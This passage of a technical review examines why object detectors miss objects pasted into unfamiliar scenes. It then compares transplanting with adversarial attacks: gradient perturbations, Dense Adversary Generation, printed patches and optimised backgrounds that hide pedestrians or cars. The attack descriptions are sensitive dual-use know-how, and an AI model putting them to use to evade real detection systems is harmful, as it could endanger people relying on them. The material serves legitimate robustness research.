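| Faster R-CNN | 142 (79.3%) | 1,356 (38.3%) |
| YOLO-World | 157 (87.7%) | 3,158 (89.2%) |

The researchers deliberately made the generated objects strange. For most of them, they combined up to four random words from the dictionary database WordNet and asked the generator for a hybrid. Even so, Grounding DINO missed the generated objects only slightly more often than it missed the real toys and animals, and Faster R-CNN missed them about half as often as the real ones.

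Changing the prompt affected the miss rate more than switching from real to generated objects. Grounding DINO missed 16.4% of generated objects with the prompt "object", 15.6% with "object . animal . person", and 54.3% with "something on the street". YOLO-World missed 89.2% with "object" and 49.4% with "object on the street". A miss rate for one of these detectors is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt is also reported.

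Grounding DINO's 16.4% miss rate came mostly from a few scenes. If the detector had missed every object in about 29 of the 179 scenes and none in the others, the rate would be the same. It missed the real object in 25 scenes, which is close to 29 and suggests that most of the misses come from difficult places rather than strange objects. The 3,539 objects are also not fully independent, because they occupy only 179 positions.

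Grounding DINO's AP, averaged over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, dropped from 54.9 on the real objects to 19.8 on the generated ones. A similar score that requires an IoU of only 0.5 barely changed, from 65.2 to 65.9. This suggests the detector found the generated objects about as reliably, but its boxes matched the annotated ones less tightly. That could happen if the generator didn't fill the whole area the researchers had marked for it.

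### Vision-language models and out-of-place objects

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can also miss objects. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested how these models handle objects that don't fit the scene. In one example, GPT-5 recognises a computer mouse in an office but misses a train in the same picture.

They began with 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph of a baseball field contains a baseball bat. They then changed the object in each question but kept the photograph and the correct answer the same. The question about the bat became a question about a vehicle that was also in the picture. When the answer was "no", they chose an absent object that fit the scene better than the original one, such as a sheep in a field that contained only a cow.

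Four models had macro F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions, but between 58 and 61 on the changed questions. Random guessing scores about 50. GPT-5 dropped from 100 to 60.8.

Visual difficulty could still contribute to the drop, although Li and colleagues argue that it can't because the photographs were identical. The object in question changes, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or blurrier than the bat. The researchers also picked the new objects by hand, and with 50 questions, each wrong answer changes the score by about two points.

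The larger test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. GPT-5 identified objects that don't fit by reading the names of the larger objects in a photograph, without seeing the picture, and judging whether each smaller object was likely to be there. Half the questions are about objects it judged unlikely, and the correct answer is "yes" because those objects are in the photograph. The other half are about absent objects that seemed plausible, picked by a model that scores how well text matches an image.

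| Model | Macro F1 on ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.55 |
| GPT-5 | 78.61 |
| InternVL3-9B | 76.87 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 74.83 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 72.48 |
| OWLv2 | 72.02 |

The last two are detectors, and Li and colleagues counted a box with a score of at least 0.25 as a "yes". The scores are much higher than in the 50-question pilot, so the pilot's drop to around 60 probably overstates the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B's published scores imply that it failed to confirm about 255 of the 1,000 objects that were present and wrongly confirmed about 153 of the 1,000 that were absent.

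The miss rate of about 25% may partly reflect object size, because ORIC-Bench takes its "yes" objects only from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, and small objects are hard to recognise in any scene. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from 2025, are the newest models in the comparison, and later models may miss fewer objects.

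## Why a detector misses a moved object

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed several causes for the failures they found in 2018, and suspected that one of them, feature interference, was behind most of the others. Some can make a detector miss the pasted object, while others mainly explain why the detector's output changes for surrounding objects. Later experiments are relevant to all of these causes, but few tested ordinary detectors on transplanted images. Many used classifiers or measured how well a detector learns from pasted objects.

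### Feature interference

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether the features of an object's surroundings interfere with the object's own features. They ran YOLOv3 on a photograph of a partly visible cat and changed only the pixels around the cat.

| What surrounds the cat | YOLOv3's label |
|---|---|
| The original photograph | zebra |
| The original pixels inside the cat's box, black outside it | zebra |
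| Black everywhere | cat |
| Random noise outside the box | dog |

The label stayed "zebra" when everything outside the box turned black, so the background inside the box was enough to produce it. The noise showed that pixels outside the box can change the label too. Interference doesn't depend on region pooling, because it also occurs in YOLOv3, which classifies an object from a single grid cell without that step.

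This example involves only one cat, which the detector mislabeled rather than missed. Black and noisy backgrounds are also unlike anything in COCO.

The seal detector in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* provides better evidence that surroundings can hide an object. It missed only 42 of 660 seals on new backgrounds, but 29 of those misses were on three types of background. Of the 44 seals placed on each, it missed 14 on beaches, eight on rocks and seven in winter scenes. It missed almost none in offices, cities or deserts.

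If unfamiliar backgrounds caused the misses, the detector should have missed more seals in offices than on beaches, where seals are far more likely to be. The paper's explanation is that sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the seals' features, which is consistent with textured backgrounds interfering with detection. But simple camouflage would have a similar effect, and people might also find those seals harder to spot.

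Zlotnikov and colleagues compared backgrounds more systematically by replacing everything outside the labelled objects with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. None of the three shows a scene, so if detectors failed only because they lost helpful context, all three should hurt detection about equally. The table gives the change in missed detections.

| Detector | Plain colour | Smooth gradient | Blurry noise |
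|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +6.5% | +6.2% | +24.2% |
| D-FINE-L | +10.8% | +20.2% | +36.8% |
| YOLO26M | −2.7% | +9.3% | +10.8% |
| RF-DETR-L | +9.2% | +10.9% | +22.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | +42.6% | +51.3% | +67.1% |
| Average | +13.3% | +19.6% | +32.4% |

Noise backgrounds harmed every detector more than plain-colour ones. Real photographs were worse still, with an average rise of 46% in the version of the test that used all 80 classes, although that version scored only one object per picture. Detectors missed more objects when the background contained more, as expected if the background interferes with detection. Losing context seems to matter less, but the plain-colour pictures kept all the labelled objects, so they retained some context, such as the monitor near a keyboard.

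### Chain reactions between boxes

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a pasted object could affect detections far away through non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes. If the pasted object partly covers another and the detector stops reporting the covered object, an overlapping box that suppression used to delete may survive. For example, if an elephant hides one chair, the box of a second chair may survive, and suppression could then delete a third box that overlaps the second.

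When the software removes duplicates one class at a time, each link in this chain needs two overlapping boxes of the same class. That can happen in a row of chairs or a crowd of people, but it is a poor explanation for why a detector stops detecting a cup on the other side of a living room, unless a line of overlapping cup boxes leads there.

Suppression can also hide the pasted object itself. Suppose one box covers the first 45% of the elephant's length and scores 0.9, while a better one covers the first 70% and scores 0.8. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.64, so the software deletes the one with the lower score, which is the better box. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.45 with the elephant, which is too low to count as a detection, so the elephant is missed.

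It is hard to tell suppression from interference by looking at a detector's output. In one of the seal photographs, removing a seal raised the detector's score for its neighbour. The removed seal's box could have been deleting the neighbour's best box (suppression), or the seal's features could have been lowering the neighbour's score (interference).

Region pooling and non-maximum suppression cannot be the whole cause of the misses. The detection transformers Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR use neither, and YOLO26M runs without suppression, yet all four missed many more objects on the new backgrounds.

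Pooling and suppression may still make things worse. Faster R-CNN uses both, and its misses rose by 42.6% on plain-colour backgrounds, compared with an average of about 6% for the other four detectors. But it is also the oldest design of the five, was trained differently, and missed a different number of objects to begin with, so the gap is only weak evidence that pooling and suppression in particular caused the larger rise.

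### Small shifts and rotations

The elephant's score changed sharply between nearby positions in the living room. One reason could be subsampling, which makes convolutional networks sensitive to tiny shifts. To save computation, many layers keep only every second position of the feature map. If a feature responds strongly at only one position, a shift of one pixel can move that response from a position the layer keeps to one it discards.

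Blurring the feature map before subsampling spreads the response out, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give an example with two inputs that differ only by a one-position shift.

| Step | First input | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
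| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

The total is still the same for both inputs after the third step. The last step, a simplified version of the thresholds in a real network, removes the feature in one case and keeps it in the other.

Azulay and Weiss measured how often shifting an image by one pixel changed an image classifier's top label. Across three networks, the label changed for 6% to 7% of images cropped the way the networks' training images were, and for 18% to 20% of images shrunk and placed on a black background. The rate was close to zero for images typical of the training set and close to 30% for the least typical.

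Training with shifted crops teaches a network to tolerate shifts mainly in images like those it has already seen, so it tolerates them less well when an object is transplanted into an unfamiliar scene, such as an elephant in a living room. Newer models are also sensitive to shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

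Detectors are also sensitive to small shifts. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each COCO photograph on a black canvas and moved it by at most one pixel in each direction. For each photograph, they picked the shift that raised AP the most and the one that lowered it the most. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Detector | Worst shifts | No selection | Best shifts |
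|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 53.9 | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.7 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 49.2 | 53.0 | 57.3 |

CenterNet, which has no standard non-maximum suppression, was the most sensitive of the three detectors. In one example, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant or a cow depending on a shift of at most one pixel. The whole photograph moved, so the animal's surroundings stayed the same.

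With shifts of up to 15 pixels on 100 photographs, RetinaNet's AP ranged from 53.6 to 75.1, around a starting value of 64.2. The researchers selected these extremes using the correct answers, and an arbitrary shift does far less damage. Because the gains and losses are nearly equal, shift sensitivity can explain why a detector alternately finds and misses an elephant as it moves across a room, but not why misses rise on average. An attacker who can try many positions would still benefit from this sensitivity.

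Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects within their own photographs by up to 40% of the picture's width or height. The detectors kept 94% of their AP on those objects, so a new position alone usually lowers accuracy only slightly.

Rotating objects in place hurt performance much more. The detectors kept 57% of their AP on the rotated objects, and misses rose by 93.5% on average, with increases ranging from 61.9% for Deformable DETR to 147.0% for Faster R-CNN. Performance fell sharply at 45 and 90 degrees and partly recovered at 180.

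Part of the drop in performance at 45 degrees could come from extra background, because a square object that fills its box takes up only half of the upright box around it once it is tilted that far. At 90 degrees the box contains no extra background, yet performance is still poor, so the detectors have evidently learned objects in their usual orientation. An experimenter who tilts an object to match a new scene could easily mistake the effect of the tilt for an effect of the scene.

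### The pasted edge

A detector might also fail because of the abrupt edge around a cut-out. Training experiments like the one in *Cut, Paste and Learn* show that detectors are sensitive to such edges.

Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, separated the effect of an object's edges from the effect of its surroundings. They trained detectors for five classes, including boats and birds, and tested them on real photographs. Ordinary training gave an average AP of 48.7. AP fell to 33.9 when every training example was an object pasted onto a random background, which gave it both the wrong surroundings and artificial edges.

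They then cut each object out, enlarged it by 20% to 50% and pasted it back over the original. Every object now had an artificial edge but the right surroundings, and AP was 51.6, slightly higher than with ordinary training. The enlargement probably helped a little. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), an extended version of this work, adds a test of mismatched lighting and concludes that neither lighting nor blending faults are critical.

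*Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) reports a box AP of 50.0 on COCO whether or not the researchers blended the pasted training objects. Blending did matter in the kitchen-product experiment of *Cut, Paste and Learn*, but the task there was to detect particular products rather than whole classes of object.

All of these experiments pasted objects into training pictures and tested on real ones, whereas transplanting pastes objects into the test pictures. Their results therefore can't rule out that pasted edges might cause errors in a detector that has never seen them.

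The composites that Zlotnikov and colleagues made are better evidence. They tested five blending strengths, and the drop in detection varied with the blending, so the join has some effect. But detectors did worse on incompatible backgrounds at every strength, including the raw cut-out. An edge that is equally abrupt on every background can't explain why some backgrounds cause more misses than others. Objects moved within their own photographs also had artificial edges, and detectors did well on them. The edge probably accounts for a small part of the misses.

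### Learned co-occurrence

The detectors that Dvornik and colleagues trained on random backgrounds had low AP. The re-pasting test makes it unlikely that the edges of the pasted objects caused this, so the low AP shows how much a detector gains from learning which things appear together. The effect varied by class. Adding randomly placed boats to the ordinary training pictures lowered the AP for boats from 47.8 to 41.9, but adding randomly placed birds raised the AP for birds from 48.8 to 55.1. Dvornik and colleagues suggest this is because birds already appear in varied surroundings in that dataset.

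To find out which pixels a trained detector uses, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, hid random parts of a photograph about 5,000 times and ran the detector on each version. They then compared the original detection with the most similar box in the new output:

similarity = IoU of the boxes × similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

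Objectness is the detector's score for whether a box contains any object, and the calculation omits it for detectors that don't compute one. If the boxes have an overlap of 0.8, the class probabilities have a similarity of 0.9 and the objectness is 0.5, their product is 0.36. Pixels count as important if removing them lowers this product.

The resulting maps show that detectors use pixels outside the box. Ski poles helped them detect skis, and a tap helped them detect the sink below it. In one picture, the surroundings of a television led a detector to label it a microwave. The method also works for objects that a detector missed. In a photograph with an undetected backpack, the straps still stood out as important, so the detector had picked up some of the right features and lost the object at a later step.

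For most detections, though, the object mattered more than its surroundings. The most important point lay inside the object's box for 96.6% of YOLOv3's detections on COCO, and inside the object's outline for 84.6%. In about 12% of detections, the point was in the box but off the object. The maps are coarse, so some of these points may be at the object's edge.

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested whether a detector would learn a false cue. They trained YOLOv3 on pictures in which they had put a blue dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. On photographs without dots, AP was about 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, in relative terms, and other classes were unaffected. In one picture, a dot placed elsewhere made the detector report a hydrant on empty background. In another, the dot was some distance from a real hydrant, and the detector labelled the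 hydrant a bottle.

Ordinary training therefore teaches a detector to rely on whatever reliably appears with an object. But the drop was modest even though the dot had appeared with every hydrant in training, so the detector must also have learned a good deal about hydrants themselves. A missing cue will probably make a detector miss an object mainly when the object's own features are already weak.

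The seal detector fits this explanation. It learned only one class, from 1,897 aerial photographs of a single national park, yet it still found nearly every seal transplanted onto an office background. When the researchers painted over the seals with plausible ice or water, it detected nothing in 36 of 44 photographs, so it relied mostly on the animal.

### Missing boxes or low scores

Zlotnikov and colleagues also asked whether a missed object gets a low score or no usable box. They called a box a candidate if it had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object and a score of at least 0.01. They then measured how much the share of objects with a candidate changed from the original photograph, and how much the average candidate score changed for objects that had one both before and after the move.

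| Backgrounds | Objects with a candidate | Score of surviving candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Least compatible fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most compatible fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

If 90 of 100 objects originally had a candidate, only about 70 would have one on the least compatible backgrounds. A surviving candidate that originally scored 0.80 would still score about 0.77. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar surroundings mainly prevent candidates from forming. Lowering the confidence threshold as far as 0.01 recovered some of the missed objects but left a substantial gap.

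This way of measuring scores may exaggerate the difference between losing candidates and lowering their scores. Suppose ten objects each have a candidate with a score of 0.8, and a new background lowers three of the scores to 0.005. Those three objects now count as having no candidate, and the average score for the other seven is still 0.8. The table would show a 30% loss of candidates and no loss of score, even though a fall in score caused every miss.

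The distribution of scores further supports their conclusion. Zlotnikov and colleagues found few objects with scores between 0.01 and 0.25, where many would be if backgrounds lowered scores gradually. Most affected objects fell to a score of zero, and the rest kept nearly the same score as before.

The pattern is less clear for the other edits. On blurry noise, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 8.4% and scores fell by 6.3%. Small objects lost far more candidates (22.0%), perhaps because they have few pixels to set against the background. For rotation, the share fell by only 1.6%, even though misses rose by 93.5%. One possible reason is that the candidate figure includes the untouched objects in each photograph. Another is that a candidate doesn't need the right label, so a rotated dog with a box labelled "sheep" would count as having one.

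### Interference and missing candidates

Feature interference and missing candidates are compatible explanations because they describe different points in the same process. Interference occurs in the features the detector computes, and an observer sees a missing candidate in its output. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) lists the places in between where a detector can lose an object.

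| Where the detector loses the object | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Proposals | No proposed box fits the object |
| Box correction | A proposed box fits, but the correction moves it off the object |
| Wrong class | Boxes that fit score highly only for another class |
| Background | Boxes that fit don't score highly for any class |
| Duplicate removal | A badly placed box with a higher score deletes a correct one |

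Most of these faults could leave an object without a candidate as Zlotnikov and colleagues define it, and which is most likely depends on the detector. The one-stage detector RetinaNet considers 163,206 boxes for a 640 by 480 pixel image, so at least one almost always fits the object. If no candidate appears in the output, every fitting box probably scored close to zero. Faster R-CNN, in the version that Miller and colleagues tested, passes only 1,000 proposals to its classifier, so it can also lose an object before classification. Interference could cause the loss either way, since the proposal scores and the class scores both depend on features that include the surroundings.

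Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar background causes misses because it offers few cues that support the object, whereas on Rosenfeld and colleagues' interference account, the background adds features that count against the object. A plain-colour background removes the supporting scene and adds almost no features, and it caused far fewer misses than noise or real photographs did. This suggests that interference is the larger effect, at least on average.

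Learned co-occurrence is also part of the explanation. Background features can reach the score through the box and the receptive field, but they cause errors only if training has given them some weight. If a detector has learned that sofas and lamps rarely appear with elephants, their features may lower the score for "elephant" and raise the score for "chair". This would explain both the missed elephants and the elephant that the detector labelled a chair in 2018.

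Miller and colleagues' procedure could test this on transplanted images because it uses the detector's internal boxes and scores, not only its final output. An experimenter could paste the same elephant onto a plain colour and into a living room, then record the score of every box that fits it. If interference is the main cause, those boxes should score well on the plain colour and much lower in the living room. If the main cause is a lack of support from the surroundings, they should score badly on both.

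## Transplanting and pixel-level perturbations as threat models

Most research on fooling image models uses pixel-level perturbations, which are small changes to many pixels that an algorithm computes to make a model fail. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found nearly the same assumptions about the attacker in well over fifty papers on defences. Such assumptions make up a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Transplanting an object differs from pixel-level perturbation on all three.

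### Perturbations with a size limit

In the standard attack, the attacker has an image *x* with the correct answer *y* and looks for the change *δ* that does the most damage within a size limit *ε*:

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

*L* is the model's loss, the number that training minimizes. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L0 norm counts how many values changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A typical L∞ limit is 8/255, which lets each red, green and blue value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

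An attacker with full access to the model can calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each colour value affects the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every value once, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls back any value that leaves the allowed range. If the limit is 128 and each step adds 3, a value that starts at 120 goes to 123, then 126, then 128 instead of 129.

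Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose that moving one colour value by one level changes a detector's raw score for "dog" by a millionth. A 640 by 480 image has 921,600 colour values, so moving each of them 8 levels in its harmful direction lowers the score by about 7.4. With the usual conversion from raw score to probability, confidence falls from 0.95 to about 0.01. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out and the score would typically move by less than 0.01. Real networks don't respond this linearly, but this is why a calculated perturbation does much more harm than random noise of the same size.

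### Hiding an object from a detector

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector gives an answer for every candidate box. For a 640 by 480 image, the number of possible boxes is on the order of the square of the number of pixels, or nearly 100 billion. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) introduced an early method for dealing with this, called Dense Adversary Generation:

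1. Use the detector's region proposal network to pick out a manageable set of candidates.
2. Give each candidate its correct label and a wrong label chosen at random.
3. Take the candidates that the detector still labels correctly, and calculate the change that lowers their correct scores and raises their wrong ones.
4. Scale this change to a fixed size and add it to the image.
5. Repeat until no candidate has its correct label, or until the iterations run out.

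The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports a recommended maximum of 150 iterations for detectors. The restriction in step 3 keeps the method from wasting changes on candidates that are already wrong. The number and size of the steps, rather than a fixed *ε*, keep the perturbation small.

Pushing candidates toward random wrong labels makes a detector misname objects. To hide an object instead, an attacker must make every candidate that covers it look like background. Suppose three candidates cover a dog, with scores of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. Non-maximum suppression normally deletes the lower two as duplicates. If the attacker lowers only the best score to 0.3, the detector still reports the dog, with a score of 0.75. The attacker has to get all three below 0.5, for example by repeatedly lowering whichever score is highest.

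An unfamiliar background can make a detector miss an object without a calculated pixel-level perturbation. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that when a detector missed an object on a new background, it usually had no usable candidate left for that object.

Recent attacks on detectors need less access to the model. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, a tool that uses only the detector's output. It looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the detection when the rest of the image is masked, then alters only pixels in that set. The paper tests it on YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and the detection transformer RT-DETR. Combined with the existing SquareAttack method, BlackCAtt reduced the share of the image that changed from 98.7% to 7.2%, with a similar success rate.

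In 62.45% of cases, the set of pixels included some outside the object's box, which supports earlier evidence that detectors rely partly on surroundings. However, changing only the outside pixels seldom hid the object. In simple one-step tests on YOLO, such as blurring or adding noise, changing pixels inside the box removed 7.8% of detections, and changing those outside removed 3.3%. For RT-DETR, both figures were 0.1% or less. In one published example, a cake disappears after a slight blur outside its box, but its initial score was only 0.273.

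### When an object counts as hidden

Attack papers often measure success by the fall in mAP, which can overstate how many objects the attack hides. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attack can instead split one good box around a pedestrian into several poor ones, or shrink it to cover only the upper body. If a box that should be 250 pixels high covers only the top 100, its IoU is 0.4 and the pedestrian counts as missed. But a self-driving car would still detect something there and could brake.

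They therefore count a person as hidden only if no reported box overlaps the person at all. By this measure, their attack succeeded on up to 52% of images against detectors they had not used to design it.

The 52% is the share of images in which the attack hides at least one person, not the share of people hidden. If ten photographs each show five pedestrians and the attack hides one in each, the success rate is 100% even though the detector still finds 40 of the 50 pedestrians. In a crowd, some hidden people may also go uncounted because a neighbour's box overlaps them.

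Cao and colleagues also tried attacking only the placement of the boxes. They could lower the IoU to around 0.6, but the detector still reported the people because the confidence scores stayed high. Their final method lowers the product of the score for containing an object, the class score and the IoU.

### Patches

A patch attack limits the area the attacker can change instead of how much each pixel can change. The attacker optimises a visible pattern that can be printed and stuck on an object or placed near it. Printing and photographing distort colours and angles, so the attacker typically optimises the pattern over many simulated rotations, sizes and lighting conditions. A smoothness penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

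In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and also tested it on SSD. They placed the patch at the centre of each object in COCO photographs. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.45.

| Patch on the object | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
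| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| Random noise | 60.10 | 52.53 | 56.19 |
| Optimised | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

The grey patch is a useful control because any patch covers part of the object. Compared with grey, the optimised pattern lowered mAP by 35 points on YOLOv5, 18 on Faster R-CNN and 25 on SSD. The attack therefore worked on a detector it wasn't designed for, and lowered that detector's mAP more than Faster R-CNN's. Cao and colleagues' objection applies because these are falls in mAP, so the number of objects that disappeared is unknown. Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors, but they show only pictures and report no success rate.

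### Perturbing only the background

*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the optimised attack closest to transplanting. The attack keeps each object's pixels unchanged, as in a hard cut-out, and fills the rest of the photograph with a pattern. It starts with a random pattern and adjusts it to lower the scores and shrink the boxes of everything the detector reports, with a penalty for rough texture. It uses the same pattern for every photograph. Background pixels can change by any amount, so the result looks like cut-out objects on strange wallpaper.

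They optimised patterns on each of 19 detectors and tested every pattern on all 19. The table shows mAP for YOLOv5x at an IoU of 0.5 on COCO validation images.

| Background | mAP of YOLOv5x |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 68.9 |
| Random noise | 59.3 |
| Pattern optimised on one of the other 18 detectors | 47.9 to 56.5 |
| Pattern optimised on YOLOv5x itself | 26.1 |

Judging by these figures, the attack transfers less well between models than Lian and colleagues conclude. Random noise alone lowers YOLOv5x's score by 9.6 points, and a pattern from another detector lowers it by 12.4 to 21.0 points. The full 42.8-point drop requires access to YOLOv5x. Objects in front of other objects, such as a phone held by a person, were also harder to hide, probably because the pattern replaces only the background and leaves the other objects in place.

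They also showed the patterns on an LED screen with a bottle in front of it, and measured the share of video frames in which the detector found the bottle. With random noise on the screen, Faster R-CNN found it in 43.3% of frames. A pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered this to 13.8%, and the same pattern lowered YOLOv5x's rate to 3.0%. But with a pattern optimised on YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN found the bottle in 91.4% of frames, about twice as often as with noise.

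The attack also transferred unevenly between detectors in a simulation with a rotating car. The background pattern hid the car from YOLOv3 in every frame, but Faster R-CNN still detected it in 97.2% of frames and YOLOv5x detected it in all of them.

### The size of a transplant

Pasting a 150 by 150 object into a 640 by 480 photograph changes 22,500 of its 307,200 pixels, or 7.3%. A perturbation with a limit of 8/255 can change every pixel, but each colour value by at most 8 levels. Which change is larger depends on the norm. The figures in the table are for a solid square that changes each colour value it covers by 80 levels, and a perturbation that changes every colour value in the photograph by the full 8. The last two rows use colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

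| Measure | Transplant | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 7.3% | 100% |
| Largest change to one value | 80 levels | 8 levels |
| Sum of all changes | about 21,200 | about 28,900 |
| Euclidean distance | about 80 | about 30 |

The transplant is smaller by the first and third measures and larger by the other two. A real object would change some values by much more than 80 levels and others hardly at all, which would raise the Euclidean distance further because that measure gives large changes extra weight. The pasted object would have to shrink to about 55 by 55 pixels, or 1% of the image, for its Euclidean distance to match the perturbation's.

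People don't judge images by any of these measures. Everyone notices an elephant in a living room, while most people would overlook the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under every norm. Images at the same Euclidean distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged.

A defence that protects against changes of up to 8 levels in pixel values gives no guarantee about a pasted object, which changes them by ten times as much. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because a limit high enough to include the elephant also includes images in which somebody has painted out the chair. A detector that ignored changes of that size would still report the chair.

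Gilmer and colleagues showed that a classifier can withstand bounded pixel changes and still fail when the background changes. They tested the best defence available in 2018 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier had been trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When they altered only background pixels, leaving the digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single straight line at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts and without any access to the model.

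### Comparing the threat models

The four methods differ in most of the ways that matter to an attacker.

| | Transplanting | Perturbation with a size limit | Patch | Background perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A missed or mislabelled object, or changes to other detections | Any error, or one chosen in advance | Usually to hide people or vehicles | To hide every object in the picture |
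| Knowledge needed | None for random pairs, the detector's output for a search | The whole model, or only its output for a slower search | The whole of one or more similar models | The whole of one or more similar models |
| Queries to the target | None if the attacker guesses, about 1,000 to scan one pair | Up to 150 steps in Dense Adversary Generation | None after training on other models | None after training on other models |
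| Computation | Copying pixels and running the detector | A new optimisation for most images | One long optimisation, then reuse | One long optimisation, then reuse |
| Visibility to people | Obvious, but can look natural | Hard to notice | Obvious printed pattern | Obvious, the whole background changes |
| Control over the wrong answer | Little | High with full access | Mostly limited to hiding | Mostly limited to hiding |
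| Transfer between models | Uncertain | Partial | Fairly good on SSD | Very uneven |
| Physical feasibility | Someone can put a real object in an odd place | Poor, because cameras distort small changes | Shown with printed patches | Shown with an LED screen |
| Covered by defences that assume a size bound | No | Yes, up to the bound | No | No |

Transplanting is simple, but it does not always take less computation than perturbing pixels. Scanning one pair of photographs takes about a thousand runs of the detector. Dense Adversary Generation takes at most 150 steps, each with one run forwards and one backwards through the network. When an attacker sees only a classifier's output, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology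 (NIST). The main advantage of transplanting is that it requires less expertise and access, because anyone with an image editor can make a transplant.

Transplanting's greatest weakness as an attack is its lack of control. An attacker with access to the model's gradients can choose the wrong label in advance and push the image towards it, while someone moving an elephant around a room has to accept whatever the detector outputs, whether a chair, a sheep or nothing. Even with guided selection, Tian and colleagues got a label chosen in advance in only about a quarter of their attempts, and they tested a classifier, not a detector.

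"Targeted" has two meanings here. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their images as not targeted, meaning that they needed no optimisation to make them. In the security literature, an attack is targeted if it is meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Random transplanting is untargeted in both senses.

There is little evidence on whether these composites transfer between detectors. Tian and colleagues' later tests on classifiers suggest that a composite that hides an object from the attacker's copy of one detector may well fail against another.

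Some defences don't assume a limit on the size of the perturbation. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes one that looks for predictions that don't fit the rest of the scene. It worked better with more proposed regions and, in general, with more objects in the picture, because there was more context to compare. Such a check might flag an elephant transplanted into a living room, but it would also flag a real one there. If the detector misses the elephant, there may be no odd label to flag.

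### Whether transplanting is an attack

Whether transplanting belongs in the literature on attacks depends partly on the definition of an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues include any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it doesn't resemble a correctly handled image. Vassilev and colleagues are narrower in their description of evasion, their term for attacks on a finished model through its inputs. They describe adversarial examples as similar to the original, often with only a minimal change.

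Transplanting fits the rest of the NIST scheme. It happens after training, the attacker controls the test image, the aim is to make the system give wrong output, and the attacker may know nothing about the model. It lacks only the similarity, and the real-world attacks that Vassilev and colleagues report often lack it too. One study examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, with methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

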